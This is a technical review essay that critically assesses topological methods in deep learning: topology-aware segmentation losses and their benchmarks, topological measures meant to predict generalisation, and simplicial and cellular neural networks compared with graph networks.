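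The clDice score gives thin vessels as much weight as thick ones. Suppose an image has two vessels, each 100 pixels long, one 21 pixels wide and the other 1 pixel wide. A mask that misses the thin one has a Dice score of 0.98 but a clDice score of 0.67. For the vessel with the one-pixel cut, though, clDice is 0.995, the same as Dice. Shit and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a perfect score on both foreground and background guarantees the right topology, but that guarantee doesn't extend to a score of 0.995. In practice, they also trained on the foreground only.

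Sometimes the correct topology is known even though nobody has labelled the image. A cross-section of the heart's left ventricle, for example, usually shows a single ring of muscle. The loss in *A Topological Loss Function for Deep-Learning based Image Segmentation using Persistent Homology* (2019) needs only the expected numbers of components and loops, and clDice can't use those numbers.

### The critique of the benchmarks

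Berger, Lux and colleagues (2024) argue in *Pitfalls of topology-aware image segmentation* that much of the evidence for topological losses comes from flawed tests, and they identify three problems.

The first is connectivity, the rule for which pixels count as joined. A diagonal line of ten pixels is one component if touching at a corner is enough, and ten components if pixels have to share a side. *Sparse cubical complexes for efficient topology-preservation in image data* (Berger, Fontana and colleagues, 2026) examined labelled airways from the ATM'26 challenge, a contest on chest scans. Each airway tree is in one piece under the looser rule, but some split into as many as 144 pieces under the stricter one.

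Labels also contain stray holes and gaps, so a network that correctly draws an unbroken membrane can be marked wrong. In *TopoMortar*, Valverde, Koga and colleagues (2025) found the same fault in CREMI. The labels they derived from it had so many holes that a prediction could improve its Betti error by adding false holes. The researchers could also make any loss look best by choosing a suitable random seed.

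The third problem is the choice of metric. A Betti error ignores location, while a clDice score depends partly on the skeleton algorithm and the thickness of the structures. Berger and colleagues found that the ranking of methods on CREMI and on DRIVE, a small set of retinal images, depended on these choices. They favour the Betti-matching error. One of them, Johannes Paetzold, had helped develop both clDice and Betti matching, so the recommendation isn't neutral, but the objection to counting features without locating them is sound.

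### Against well-tuned standard losses

*TopoMortar* introduces a data set designed to separate the benefit of topological knowledge from a loss's other advantages. Its 420 images are cropped from photographs of brick walls, in which the mortar should form one connected network and most bricks are holes in it. The labels are accurate, and the test images include both familiar walls and walls with shadows, graffiti, new colours or objects in the way. Each loss was used in ten training runs with different random seeds. The table gives average Betti errors for four of the eight losses, some of them also with an augmentation that randomly changes the colours of the training images.

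| Training loss | Components, familiar walls | Loops, familiar walls | Components, altered walls | Loops, altered walls | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy + Dice | 3.3 | 2.1 | 197 | 88 | 2.3 |
| Hu and colleagues' loss | 3.1 | 2.7 | 193 | 99 | 49.6 |
| Skeleton Recall | 3.1 | 1.7 | 180 | 97 | 7.1 |
| clDice | 1.2 | 1.4 | 81 | 52 | 3.1 |
| Cross-entropy + Dice, with colour changes | 1.9 | 2.0 | 70 | 53 | – |
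| clDice, with colour changes | 0.6 | 1.0 | 17 | 15 | – |

The persistent-homology loss took over 20 times as long as the standard loss and barely improved the results. clDice did much better, but it needed nearly three times the graphics memory. On the altered walls, varying the colours helped the standard loss about as much as switching to clDice did, and combining the two worked best. If a paper reports a gain from a topological loss without strong augmentation, augmentation might therefore have produced the same gain with fewer computing resources.

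clDice is less reliable than this table suggests. On FIVES, a set of 800 retinal images, the same study found that it cut the component error from 44 to 17. But Valverde, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-Quality Image Segmentation*, tested it on FIVES again in a different training framework, after tuning it, and got 37 against 11 for the standard loss. The standard loss had become four times more accurate, so clDice had less room to improve on it, but this doesn't explain why clDice itself got worse. Across the three medical data sets of tubular structures in the 2026 study, most of the specialised losses failed to beat cross-entropy plus Dice.

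That study also proposes a simpler remedy. During training, each pixel's score is replaced with the worst score among neighbours of the same class, usually in a 3 × 3 window, so a pixel that breaks a vessel counts several times. This takes three lines of code and uses neither homology nor skeletons. On FIVES, it reduced the standard loss's component error from 10.8 to 6.9. Hu and colleagues' loss gave 8.1, but the difference between 6.9 and 8.1 is well within the variation the study reports. The remedy also lowered the error of every other loss the team tried it with on FIVES. On multiple sclerosis lesions, which are very small, it made the results worse.

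The best evidence for a loss based on persistent homology comes from Berger and colleagues in 2026. Their version of Betti matching leaves out regions confidently classified as background, which made barcode extraction 6 to 78 times faster. After training a network on cross-entropy plus Dice until it stopped improving, they continued training with each loss. They tried six weights for each topological loss and gave the standard loss the same number of extra epochs. They evaluated the results on held-out images, using three random seeds.

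| Data set | Betti-matching error: standard loss | clDice | Sparse Betti matching | Dice score: standard → sparse | Training time relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATM'26, airways | 102 | 84.8 | 18.8 | 0.945 → 0.945 | 1.15 |
| NISB-B, synthetic neuron boundaries | 367,300 | 208,700 | 80,000 | 0.785 → 0.779 | 1.14 |
| BraTS-METS, brain metastases | 5.87 | 5.33 | 4.16 | 0.685 → 0.689 | 1.08 |
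| MMWHS, heart muscle in 3D | 3.73 | 2.52 | 2.19 | 0.837 → 0.838 | 1.05 |
| FIVES, retinal vessels | 64.7 | 59.4 | 40.3 | 0.915 → 0.911 | 1.40 |
| ACDC, heart muscle in 2D | 0.241 | 0.116 | 0.109 | 0.893 → 0.894 | 1.68 |

The reductions against the standard loss range from 29% to 82%, with almost no change in overlap. This is a real improvement over a strong baseline, with modest drawbacks. But on FIVES, Betti matching only tied with the graph-based method for two-dimensional images described in *Topograph* (2024), and its lead over clDice on the two heart data sets was not significant.

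The choice of score also favours Betti matching, because the team used the Betti-matching error to select and judge the models, and their loss minimises a continuous version of it. The other measures barely changed. On the airways, the clDice score rose only from 0.900 to 0.906. The team attributes this to the influence of region size on those measures, which is plausible, but a test on something doctors or biologists need, such as simulated airflow or traced neurons, would be more convincing.

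The airway challenge offers some evidence of this kind, because its organisers also score how much of the tree a mask recovers in one connected piece. Berger and colleagues' entry, which came third, used topology after training to find disconnected branches and raise the probabilities along the best path back to the main tree. This repair added a median of 7 voxels per scan. In their own tests with a network trained on the standard loss, it raised the detected tree length by 2.8 points and the detected branches by 4.2. It also used a cutoff of 0.1 instead of 0.5, which may account for part of the gain. The repair needs only H0, so it again amounts to computing a spanning tree, and it works on a network trained without a topological loss.

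### Topological autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that compresses each data point to a few numbers and then reconstructs it. *Topological Autoencoders* (2019) adds a loss that compares the barcode of each training batch before and after compression. Every nonzero birth or death in a point cloud's barcode is the distance between two particular points, so the gradient moves those two points closer or further apart.

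The experiments on the topological autoencoder used only H0, so the loss preserves the edge lengths of minimum spanning trees. It takes the tree in the original space and penalises any change in the length of its edges after compression, then does the same in reverse for the tree in the compressed space. The experiments compared this autoencoder with principal component analysis, Isomap, t-SNE, UMAP and an ordinary autoencoder. On an artificial data set of ten high-dimensional spheres inside an eleventh, only the topological autoencoder kept the outer sphere around the others. Comparing it with an autoencoder that preserves an equal number of randomly chosen distances would test whether the tree matters or whether any set of distances would do. *Topological Autoencoders++* (2025) extends the method to loops.

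## Can topology predict how well a trained network will generalise?

A network generalises well if it performs about as well on new data as on its training data. The difference in performance is called the generalisation gap. A network that classifies 100% of its training images correctly and 92% of new ones has a gap of 8 percentage points. A small gap doesn't guarantee high accuracy, since a network that guesses at random has no gap.

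Measuring the generalisation gap normally takes labelled examples that the network hasn't trained on. A measure that didn't need them would leave more data for training, and engineers could use it to decide when to stop training or which of several networks to keep. It might also help explain why large networks often generalise well despite having enough parameters to memorise random labels. That makes the number of parameters a poor guide to the gap.

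The main topological proposals are based on either a network's weights or the path those weights follow during training. Both kinds use only H0, so in practice they compute spanning trees.

### Neural persistence

Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Persistence*, treat each layer of a fully connected network as a weighted graph. The neurons on either side of the layer are the nodes. Each connection is an edge, and its strength w is the absolute value of its weight divided by the largest absolute weight in the network. All the nodes are present from the start, and the edges appear from strongest to weakest. An edge that joins two separate components ends a bar of length 1 − w. Leaving out the component that never dies, the neural persistence of the layer is

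$$\mathrm{NP} = \Big(\sum_{w} (1-w)^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

where the sum runs over the edges of the maximum spanning tree and p is usually 2. Rieck and colleagues divide this by the largest value possible for a layer of that size, then average over the layers.

Neural persistence depends on where a layer's large weights are as well as on how large they are. Suppose a layer has three inputs and three outputs, with four weights of 1 and five of 0. If the four weights of 1 connect two of the inputs to two of the outputs, three of them are enough to join those four neurons and the fourth is redundant. The other two neurons join only at weight 0, which gives two bars of length 1 and a neural persistence of √2, or about 1.41. If the weights of 1 form no closed loop, none of them is redundant, so only one bar of length 1 remains and the neural persistence is 1.

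Dropout and batch normalisation are common ways to improve training. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, networks trained with either had higher neural persistence than plain ones. The more practical claim is that neural persistence can be used for early stopping. The usual rule halts training when the loss on a held-out validation set stops improving. Rieck and colleagues instead halt it when neural persistence stops rising, which requires no validation data. They compared the two rules on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, under 625 combinations of patience and warm-up time. On average, their rule stopped half an epoch earlier (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and lost only 0.08 percentage points of accuracy.

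They also tried a simpler statistic, the norm of all the weights, which never triggered a stop. They concluded that neural persistence captures information that would otherwise stay hidden among the weights. But in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence* (2023), Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues found that another simple statistic, the variance of the weights, works about as well. Compared with neural persistence, using variance to decide when to stop led to two more epochs of training on average and slightly higher test accuracy.

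The researchers' theoretical analysis had suggested that two things affect neural persistence: the variance of the weights, and whether the large weights cluster on a few neurons. To separate the two, they shuffled the weights within each layer, which preserves the variance but destroys the arrangement. In linear classifiers, which have only one layer, shuffling changed neural persistence a lot, so the arrangement mattered. But the arrangement was much the same in every classifier trained on the same data, and within each data set the logarithm of the variance explained about 99% of the differences in neural persistence.

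In networks with two to four layers, the arrangement of the weights mattered only in the first layer. Shuffling the weights in a later layer mostly changed its neural persistence by less than 0.02, about as much as retraining from a different random start. None of the 144 statistical tests on later layers detected an effect of shuffling, while 60 of the 72 tests on first layers did. For most of a deep network, then, neural persistence measures the variance of the weights but takes more computation than calculating the variance directly.

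Girrbach and colleagues proposed deep graph persistence as a replacement for neural persistence. It standardises the weights in each layer to remove differences in mean and variance. It then links every network input directly to every output, with a strength equal to the weakest connection on the best path between them, and computes the spanning tree of that graph. Deep graph persistence was no better than neural persistence for early stopping.

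A version that multiplies the weights by a given image's activations did better at another task, detecting corrupted images. With 100 images per test from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it detected randomly blacked-out pixels 80% of the time, compared with 59% for an earlier topological method and 37% for a test on the network's output probabilities. It did worse than the other methods on subtler changes such as rotation and zoom. Only part of the improvement came from the topology. On MNIST images with Gaussian noise, standardising each layer raised the earlier topological method's score from 37% to 75%, and also tracing paths through the whole network raised it to 79%.

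### The dimension of a training run

Training produces a sequence of weight vectors, one per step. If a network has a million weights, each vector is a point in a million-dimensional space, but the points may lie near a much simpler shape. Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, estimate the dimension of that shape as follows:

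1. Save the weights from the last few hundred steps of training.
2. Draw random samples of these points, of increasing size n.
3. For each sample, add up the lengths of the H0 bars to get a total E(n).
4. Plot log E(n) against log n and fit a straight line with slope m.
5. Report 1/(1 − m) as the dimension.

This works because n points spread evenly through a d-dimensional region have a spacing proportional to n^(−1/d). Their spanning tree has n − 1 edges of roughly that length, so

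$$E(n) \propto n \cdot n^{-1/d} = n^{1-1/d}$$

Along a curve, extra points only cut the same total length into smaller pieces, so the slope is 0 and the dimension is 1. On a surface, four times as many points give twice the total length, so the slope is 1/2 and the dimension is 2. The formal definition raises each bar length to a power α and adds up the results. The persistent-homology dimension is the smallest α (strictly, the infimum) for which this sum stays bounded however many points one picks from the shape.

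Birdal and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the largest gap anywhere on the training trajectory W satisfies

$$\sup_{w \in W} |\hat R(w) - R(w)| \le 2B\sqrt{\frac{(\dim_{PH} W + 1)\,\log^2(nL^2)}{n} + \frac{\log(7M/\gamma)}{n}}$$

Here n is the number of training examples, R̂ is the average loss on them, and R is the expected loss on new data. The theorem assumes that the trajectory is a compact set, that the loss never exceeds B, that the loss differs between any two weight vectors by at most L times the distance between them, and that n is large enough. It also assumes that some constant M limits how strongly the trajectory depends on which examples are in the training set. Birdal and colleagues don't estimate M.

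With 50,000 examples, a dimension of 3 and B = L = 1, the first term alone allows a gap of 0.19. At a dimension of 8, it allows 0.29. The approach is attractive because the bound doesn't include the number of parameters.

For the image network AlexNet on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the Kendall correlation between dimension and gap was 0.93, 0.36 and 0.73 at three batch sizes. This correlation is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. When Birdal and colleagues added the dimension to the training loss of a small network, test accuracy improved, mostly at learning rates where ordinary training had done badly.

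### Controlling for the learning rate

The networks in these comparisons differed in learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and in batch size, the number of examples per step. Both settings can affect the gap, and the learning rate also affects how widely the weights move during training. A correlation between dimension and gap could therefore arise even if neither influenced the other.

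Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, checked for this by training networks on a grid of six learning rates and six batch sizes. They computed the dimension first with Euclidean distance and then with the average difference between two networks' losses on the training examples, a distance introduced by Benjamin Dupuis and colleagues in 2023. The table gives Kendall correlations with the gap.

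| Network and data | Dimension, Euclidean | Dimension, loss-based | Weight norm | Learning rate ÷ batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, house prices | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| 7 layers, house prices | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.81 | −0.84 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.61 | 0.71 | −0.88 | −0.90 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.69 | −0.14 | −0.91 | −0.91 |

The norm is the length of the final weight vector, and its correlation was stronger than either dimension's in every row. That correlation changes sign between house prices and images, so the norm doesn't predict generalisation in the same way across tasks either. On the image tasks, the ratio of learning rate to batch size did at least as well as the norm, and the experimenter knows that ratio before training starts.

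Tan and colleagues then held the batch size fixed, regressed both the dimension and the gap on the learning rate, and correlated the residuals. For the Euclidean dimension, about two-thirds of the 24 combinations of network and batch size showed no significant correlation. The loss-based dimension still had a significant correlation in 17 of the 24, and Tan and colleagues suggest that it may be the better measure. But on the house-price data, seven of its eight significant correlations were negative, so a higher dimension went with a smaller gap, the opposite of what the theory suggests.

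A second test, based on mutual information, gave different results. It detected a link in 20 of 24 cases on house prices but only 4 of 24 on MNIST. Failing to detect a link doesn't prove there is none, and Tan and colleagues found no pattern that explains when the dimension predicts generalisation.

They also made networks generalise badly on purpose, by training each one on random labels until it had memorised them and then training it on the real labels from that starting point. The dimension should have been higher for these networks than for normally trained ones. It was higher for AlexNet on CIFAR-10, but lower for a five-layer network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. This failure is more worrying than a weak correlation, because a measure of generalisation is most useful when training has gone wrong in a way that the usual settings don't reveal.

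The last experiment varied the width of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100. As the network widened, test accuracy rose, fell and rose again, a pattern known as double descent, while the gap moved in only one direction. The Euclidean dimension followed the accuracy and the loss-based one was erratic, so neither tracked the gap.

None of this refutes the theorem, which only gives an upper bound on the gap. A network with a higher bound can still have a smaller gap than one with a lower bound. Tan and colleagues suspect that the theorem's assumptions may fail in practice, or that the term for dependence on the data sometimes outweighs the dimension.

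### Bounds for finite training runs

The theorem has another problem. Real training takes a finite number of steps, and a finite set of points has dimension 0, whatever slope the fitted line has. Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024), in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, avoid this by using the total bar length E itself. When bar lengths enter with power 1, their bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − ζ, is

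$$\sup_{w \in W} \big(R(w) - \hat R(w)\big) \le 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1+KE)}{n}} + \frac{2B}{\sqrt n} + 3B\sqrt{\frac{I + \log(1/\zeta)}{2n}}$$

where K = 4L√n/B and I measures how much the trajectory depends on the training data. They prove a similar bound for positive magnitude, a variant of a quantity called magnitude that counts the effectively distinct points in a set. For two points at distance d, viewed at scale s, the magnitude is 2/(1 + e^(−sd)), which is close to 1 when they nearly coincide and close to 2 when they are far apart.

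They tested both quantities on vision transformers, which apply the transformer architecture to images, and on graph neural networks. They again varied the learning rate and batch size. These are the Kendall correlations with the gap, using the loss-based distance:

| Network and data | Dimension | Total bar length | Positive magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Swin, CIFAR-100 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
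| GraphSAGE, MNIST as graphs | −0.35 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| GatedGCN, MNIST as graphs | −0.06 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

The new measures predict generalisation clearly better than the dimension does. They work even when only the batch size varies. For ViT on CIFAR-10, the correlation is then 0.67 for total bar length and −0.67 for the dimension.

This doesn't answer the objection about the learning rate. If a higher learning rate doubles every distance between the points, the total bar length doubles too, while the estimated dimension stays the same. The new measure may therefore do better because it reflects how far the network moved, which has little to do with topology. The average distance between saved points would be a good matched baseline. The main comparison covers only dimension, bar length and versions of magnitude, so it also leaves out the weight norm, which had beaten the dimension in all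 of Tan and colleagues' experiments.

The bound can't be used to certify that a network will generalise, because Andreeva and colleagues know of no way to compute I. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Tuci, Bastian and colleagues, 2025) replaces I with a stability constant, which measures how much the trajectory changes when some training examples are swapped for others. The new bound shrinks more slowly than the earlier one as the data set grows, and it holds only on average over training sets.

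Tuci and colleagues estimated ceilings of 68% to 105% on the generalisation gap for a vision transformer, whose true gaps were 6% to 13%. For GraphSAGE, the estimates were 48% to 76%, against gaps of about 5%. A ceiling of 48% rules out larger gaps, but it's far too loose for choosing between networks. These figures also don't use topology, because the team avoided estimating L by using a simpler bound that depends on the number of training steps instead of the bar lengths. The stability constant is an optimistic estimate, since they could check only 500 held-out examples. When they did compute bar lengths, the correlation between those lengths and the gap weakened as the training set grew, especially for GraphSAGE.

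*Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) extends the tests to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Both measures correlated well with the gap, although the result for total bar length was less clear on MNIST. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) still describes the data-dependence term as essentially intractable for the optimisers people use, and stability as the only known way to avoid it.

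The case is weaker still for larger models. Andreeva and colleagues left language models to future work. *Emergent Low-Dimensional Topological Dynamics Dictate Generalization and Escape Mechanics* (2026) states a topological bound meant for billion-parameter networks, but says that nobody can compute its topological terms at that size. The correlations would be easier to test than the bounds, because the loss-based distance requires only each checkpoint's losses on a fixed sample of training text. An experimenter could then compare the resulting bar lengths with the weight norm and the learning rate across a set of fine-tuning runs.

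## Do networks built on triangles and cells beat graph networks?

Unlike barcodes and topological losses, topological deep learning changes the network itself. The network stores features on triangles and larger pieces as well as on points and edges, and sends messages among all of them. The idea began as a fix for a known defect in graph neural networks.

### What a graph network misses

A graph neural network keeps a list of numbers for each node. In every layer, each node collects a message from each of its neighbours and uses the total to update its own list:

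$$h_v^{(t+1)} = U\Big(h_v^{(t)},\; \sum_{u \sim v} M\big(h_v^{(t)}, h_u^{(t)}\big)\Big)$$

Here h_v^(t) is the list at node v after t layers, and the sum runs over the neighbours of v. Training sets the functions M and U, which are the same at every node. To describe a whole graph, the network adds up or averages the final lists, a step called the readout.

A graph network gives the same output for a hexagon and a pair of separate triangles if all the nodes start with the same numbers. Both graphs have six nodes and six edges, and every node has two neighbours. Every node therefore receives the same messages in the first layer, so the nodes are still identical after it, and the same is true of every later layer. More layers or more training can't help, because the nodes stay identical whatever weights the network learns.

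In 1968 Weisfeiler and Leman described a test for telling graphs apart that works like message passing, but with colours. It gives every node the same colour, repeatedly recolours each node according to its own colour and those of its neighbours, and then compares how many nodes of each colour the graphs have. A message-passing network can separate two unlabelled graphs only if this test can. Chen, Villar and colleagues (2020) proved in *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?* that such networks also can't count the induced copies of any connected pattern with three or more nodes, such as a triangle.

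The limit depends on the nodes starting out alike, so it is easier to get around than it sounds. One way is to use a random-walk encoding, which gives each node the probability that a random walk from it is back at that node after one step, two steps, three steps and so on. After three steps, the probability is 1/4 in a triangle and 0 in a hexagon, so an ordinary graph network can tell the two graphs apart if each node carries this one extra number. Such descriptions of a node's surroundings are called structural encodings, and a fair test of topological networks has to include graph networks that use one.

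### Lifting a graph to a complex

Bodnar, Frasca and colleagues (2021), in *Weisfeiler and Lehman Go Topological*, took a different way out. They first convert the graph into a simplicial complex by filling in every triangle, every set of four mutually connected nodes, and so on. This conversion is called a lifting. Their network then keeps features on every simplex and passes four kinds of message. Take the edge ab of a filled triangle abc. It receives messages from:

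- its boundary, the nodes a and b
- the triangle abc, and any other triangle that contains it
- every edge that shares a node with it
- the edges ac and bc, which belong to the same triangle.

After lifting, the pair of triangles has two 2-simplices and the hexagon has none, so the network separates them. Bodnar and colleagues proved that the lifted colouring test is strictly more powerful than the original, and that it keeps its full power with only the first and last kinds of message. They also proved that it is "not less powerful" than 3-WL, a test that colours triples of nodes and needs much more computation. This means only that the lifted test separates at least one pair of graphs on which 3-WL fails.

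In this procedure, an ordinary search algorithm finds the triangles before the network processes the data. The network's advantage is that its input already includes them in a convenient form, much as a structural encoding would provide.

Triangles are of little use in chemistry, where most rings have five or six atoms. A second paper by Bodnar, Frasca and colleagues, *Weisfeiler and Lehman Go Cellular* (2021), replaced simplices with cells, which can have any number of sides. The method glues a disc onto each ring of a molecule, so benzene gets one six-sided cell. Atoms, bonds and rings all carry features, and two bonds on opposite sides of a ring can exchange a message in one layer, where a graph network would need several.

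In early tests on six standard graph-classification datasets, the simplicial network performed about as well as other graph networks. On NCI1, a set of molecules with almost no triangles, it scored 82.8%, against 82.7% for GIN, a graph network of similar design. On IMDB-B, where the average graph has 392 triangles, it scored 75.6% against GIN's 75.1%, a gap far smaller than the variation between test folds.

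A simplicial network did better than a graph network at classifying paths across a surface with holes. In a synthetic test, it scored 85.3%, against 61.0% for a graph network that handled direction in the same way but couldn't use the triangles. A version of the simplicial network that also kept track of direction reached 95.2%. On the task of telling clockwise from anticlockwise paths of real ocean drifters around Madagascar, the first simplicial network scored 71.5% and the graph network 63.5%, a difference of about three of the 40 test paths. The cellular network gave the strongest results, reaching what was then the state of the art on several sets of molecules.

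Mathilde Papillon and colleagues made a broader case for topological networks in the survey *Architectures of Topological Deep Learning* (2023). They argued that graphs record only relations between pairs, but social interactions can involve more than two people and electrostatic ones more than two atoms. They also wrote that topological networks achieve state-of-the-art performance on many tasks. In the title of a 2024 position paper, Theodore Papamarkou and colleagues called the field "the new frontier for relational learning".

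The argument about groups holds for data that record groups but not for lifted graphs, because a complex made from a graph contains no information that wasn't already in the graph. For example, if Ann, Bob and Carol are friends in pairs, a lifting fills in their triangle whether or not the three have ever met as a group.

### Fifteen wins out of 22

*TopoBench* (Telyatnikov, Bernardez and colleagues, 2024) reports the first broad comparison under one set of rules. Higher-order networks came first on 15 of 22 data sets, graph networks came first on six, and the two tied on one. The paper reports that the higher-order lead exceeded one standard deviation on nine data sets. On the county-statistics data sets where graph networks won, higher-order networks were close behind.

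"Higher-order" here includes hypergraph networks, which group nodes into sets but have no triangles or cells in the topological sense. The table lists hypergraph networks separately for eight of the data sets. Higher scores are better except on ZINC and Income, where the score measures error.

| Data set | Best graph network | Best simplicial or cell network | Best hypergraph network |
|---|---|---|---|
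| ZINC, molecules | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Roman Empire, word graph | 84.0 | 89.2 | 81.0 |
| REDDIT, discussions | 82.0 | 85.5 | 83.2 |
| NCI109, molecules | 74.4 | 77.1 | 74.9 |
| Citeseer, citations | 75.5 | 75.6 | 74.9 |
| Cora, citations | 87.2 | 87.4 | 88.9 |
| IMDB-BIN, film casts | 72.0 | 70.9 | 71.0 |
| Income, US counties | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

Hypergraph networks alone account for six of the 15 wins. Without them, simplicial and cell networks are ahead of the best graph network on 10 data sets, behind on 11 and level on one, by the published averages. One of the losses was on Tolokers, a graph of crowdworkers, where every simplicial and cell network ran out of memory.

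The benchmark used a single fixed lifting for each type of complex, and the team reasonably interprets the result as an advantage that holds even without tuning the lifting. But the only graph networks tested were GCN, GIN and GAT, which are plain message-passing networks. The benchmark included no graph transformers and did not test structural encodings separately. The simplicial and cell networks also had a choice of two readouts, which could greatly affect performance. On ZINC, switching readouts reduced one cell network's error from 0.70 to 0.34, a bigger difference than that between the best graph network and the best cell network.

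The large gains on ZINC are probably real, since rings matter in chemistry and the plain graph networks had no direct way to detect them. But the gains don't show that a network needs cells to use rings.

### Surfaces cut into triangles

Lifted graphs are a poor test of topology because their triangles come from the graph, and triangulated surfaces are a better one. MANTRA is a collection of surfaces and three-dimensional spaces cut into triangles or tetrahedra. The task is to identify each space, such as a torus, and the correct answer does not depend on how the space is cut.

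For closed surfaces, mathematicians have known the complete answer for a century. Two numbers of a sort settle the matter. The first is the Euler characteristic,

$$\chi = V - E + F$$

where V, E and F are the numbers of nodes, edges and triangles. The surface of a tetrahedron has χ = 4 − 6 + 4 = 2, as does every other triangulated sphere, and every torus has χ = 0. The second is whether the surface is orientable, meaning that one can assign a clockwise direction to all its triangles consistently. The torus is orientable. The Klein bottle also has χ = 0 but isn't.

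In *No Triangulation Without Representation*, Schmidt, Carrasco and colleagues (2026) extended MANTRA to 22 types of surface, with 2,500 triangulations each, and nine types of three-dimensional space, with 5,000 each. They limited every network to 500,000 parameters, tuned each on validation data and shuffled the node numbers so that no network could exploit their order. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class.

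| Method | Type | Surfaces, balanced accuracy | 3D spaces, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphormer | Graph transformer | 96.85% | 89.57% |
| RG-GCN | Graph network | 92.30% | 89.82% |
| GCN | Graph network | 89.55% | 89.83% |
| SCCNN | Simplicial network | 87.93% | 82.69% |
| CWN | Cell network | 71.10% | 84.60% |
| Counting simplices | No neural network | 68.18% | 82.44% |

The last row uses only the Euler characteristic, χ, for surfaces and a random forest on the numbers of simplices for 3D spaces. The surface score of 68.18% is 15/22, the expected score if seven values of χ were each shared by two classes and the method guessed one of the two. The cell network was only three points better than the Euler characteristic alone. In 3D, the simplicial network beat the random forest by a quarter of a point.

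But the graph networks also used information about the triangles. Graphormer did best on surfaces when its input was the Hasse diagram, a graph that contains the whole complex. It has one node for every point, edge and triangle, and links each triangle to its edges and each edge to its endpoints. The other two graph networks did best on the dual graph, which has one node per triangle and links triangles that share an edge. So the higher-order information was useful when written as an ordinary graph, even though the specialised networks lost.

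I would not read the table as proof that graph networks are inherently better at this, only that the higher-order ones showed no advantage on data made for them. On surfaces, all three graph networks did best with random-walk encodings, which the team didn't give to the higher-order networks. Those had only random features or coordinates along a curve. The gap between GCN and SCCNN on surfaces is under two points, and a better encoding might well close it. The team also couldn't test the more powerful higher-order designs, because they were too slow or had no usable code. The CWN program it used differs a good deal from the published design, and in 3D it ignored the tetrahedra.

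### Cutting the same surface more finely

The more damaging experiment changes the triangulation but keeps the surface, so the correct label stays the same. Placing a new point inside a triangle and joining it to the three corners adds one node, three edges and a net two triangles. For the tetrahedron, χ becomes 5 − 9 + 6, which is still 2.

Schmidt and colleagues trained the networks on surfaces with at most 20 nodes, then tested them on versions refined to 21–24 nodes and on much finer ones. Every network's accuracy fell sharply at the first refinement. On surfaces it dropped below the 68% achievable from the Euler characteristic alone, and with further refinement it fell to chance, about 4.5% for 22 classes. Accuracy also collapsed in 3D. The training data already included triangulations altered by local moves of this kind, which should have helped.

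A network that had learned to compute V − E + F would have stayed at 68% or better, because the formula works for a mesh of any size. The networks must have relied instead on patterns typical of small triangulations, such as how many triangles meet at a point. Schmidt and colleagues describe this as learning combinatorics rather than topology.

There is a partial excuse for the graph networks. Every edge of a closed surface lies in two triangles, so if each node has d edges on average, the Euler characteristic simplifies to

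$$\chi = V\left(1 - \frac{d}{6}\right)$$

The graph networks in this study averaged over their nodes in the readout, which can recover d but discards V. They therefore had to infer the size of the mesh from indirect clues, which are likely to be misleading on meshes larger than those in the training set. But the two higher-order networks summed in the readout, so they had access to the totals, and their performance on larger meshes collapsed too. Neural networks often do badly on inputs larger than any they have trained on. That may be all that happened here, but it would still mean that none of these networks had learned the invariant.

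### Shapes that higher-order messages can't separate

These networks can at least compute the Euler characteristic. In *Topological Blindspots*, Eitan, Gelberg and colleagues (2024) proved that standard higher-order message-passing networks cannot compute diameter, orientability, planarity or homology. For each property, they constructed two complexes that differ in it but give the same output in every such network.

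The proof uses the hexagon argument in a higher dimension. Joining the ends of a strip of p squares makes a cylinder, and giving the strip a half twist first makes a Möbius strip. A cylinder of 2p squares wraps exactly twice around either one, and each of its cells has the same surroundings as the cell beneath it. If all cells start with identical features, then each cell of the long cylinder receives the same messages as the cell beneath it in every layer. The short cylinder and the Möbius strip end up with the same collection of features, so no readout can distinguish them. A similar argument shows that these networks can't distinguish one torus from two separate smaller ones with the same total number of nodes.

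This result is awkward for a field that aims to use topology. Graph networks can't tell some inputs apart, and adding triangles leaves the same problem one dimension higher. Like the corresponding result for graphs, the theorem assumes that no features distinguishing such inputs have been added beforehand, so adding a barcode could let the network tell them apart.

Eitan and colleagues propose storing features for combinations of cells as well as for single cells. With large enough combinations, a network can separate any two complexes that differ, but the computing resources needed grow exponentially with the size of the combination. Their practical version, SMCN, works mostly with pairs. In effect, it makes a copy of the complex for each cell, marks that cell and passes messages in every copy. This is enough to tell the cylinder from the Möbius strip. The edges that belong to only one square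 form two loops of length p on the cylinder and a single loop of length 2p on the Möbius strip, so a mark passed around a loop returns to its starting point after p steps on the cylinder and 2p on the Möbius strip.

SMCN distinguished every pair of tori in a test constructed to make ordinary higher-order networks fail, and those networks distinguished none. SMCN also predicted the number of enclosed voids in lifted molecules with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for a higher-order network designed for the task and 42.2% for the cellular network of Bodnar and colleagues.

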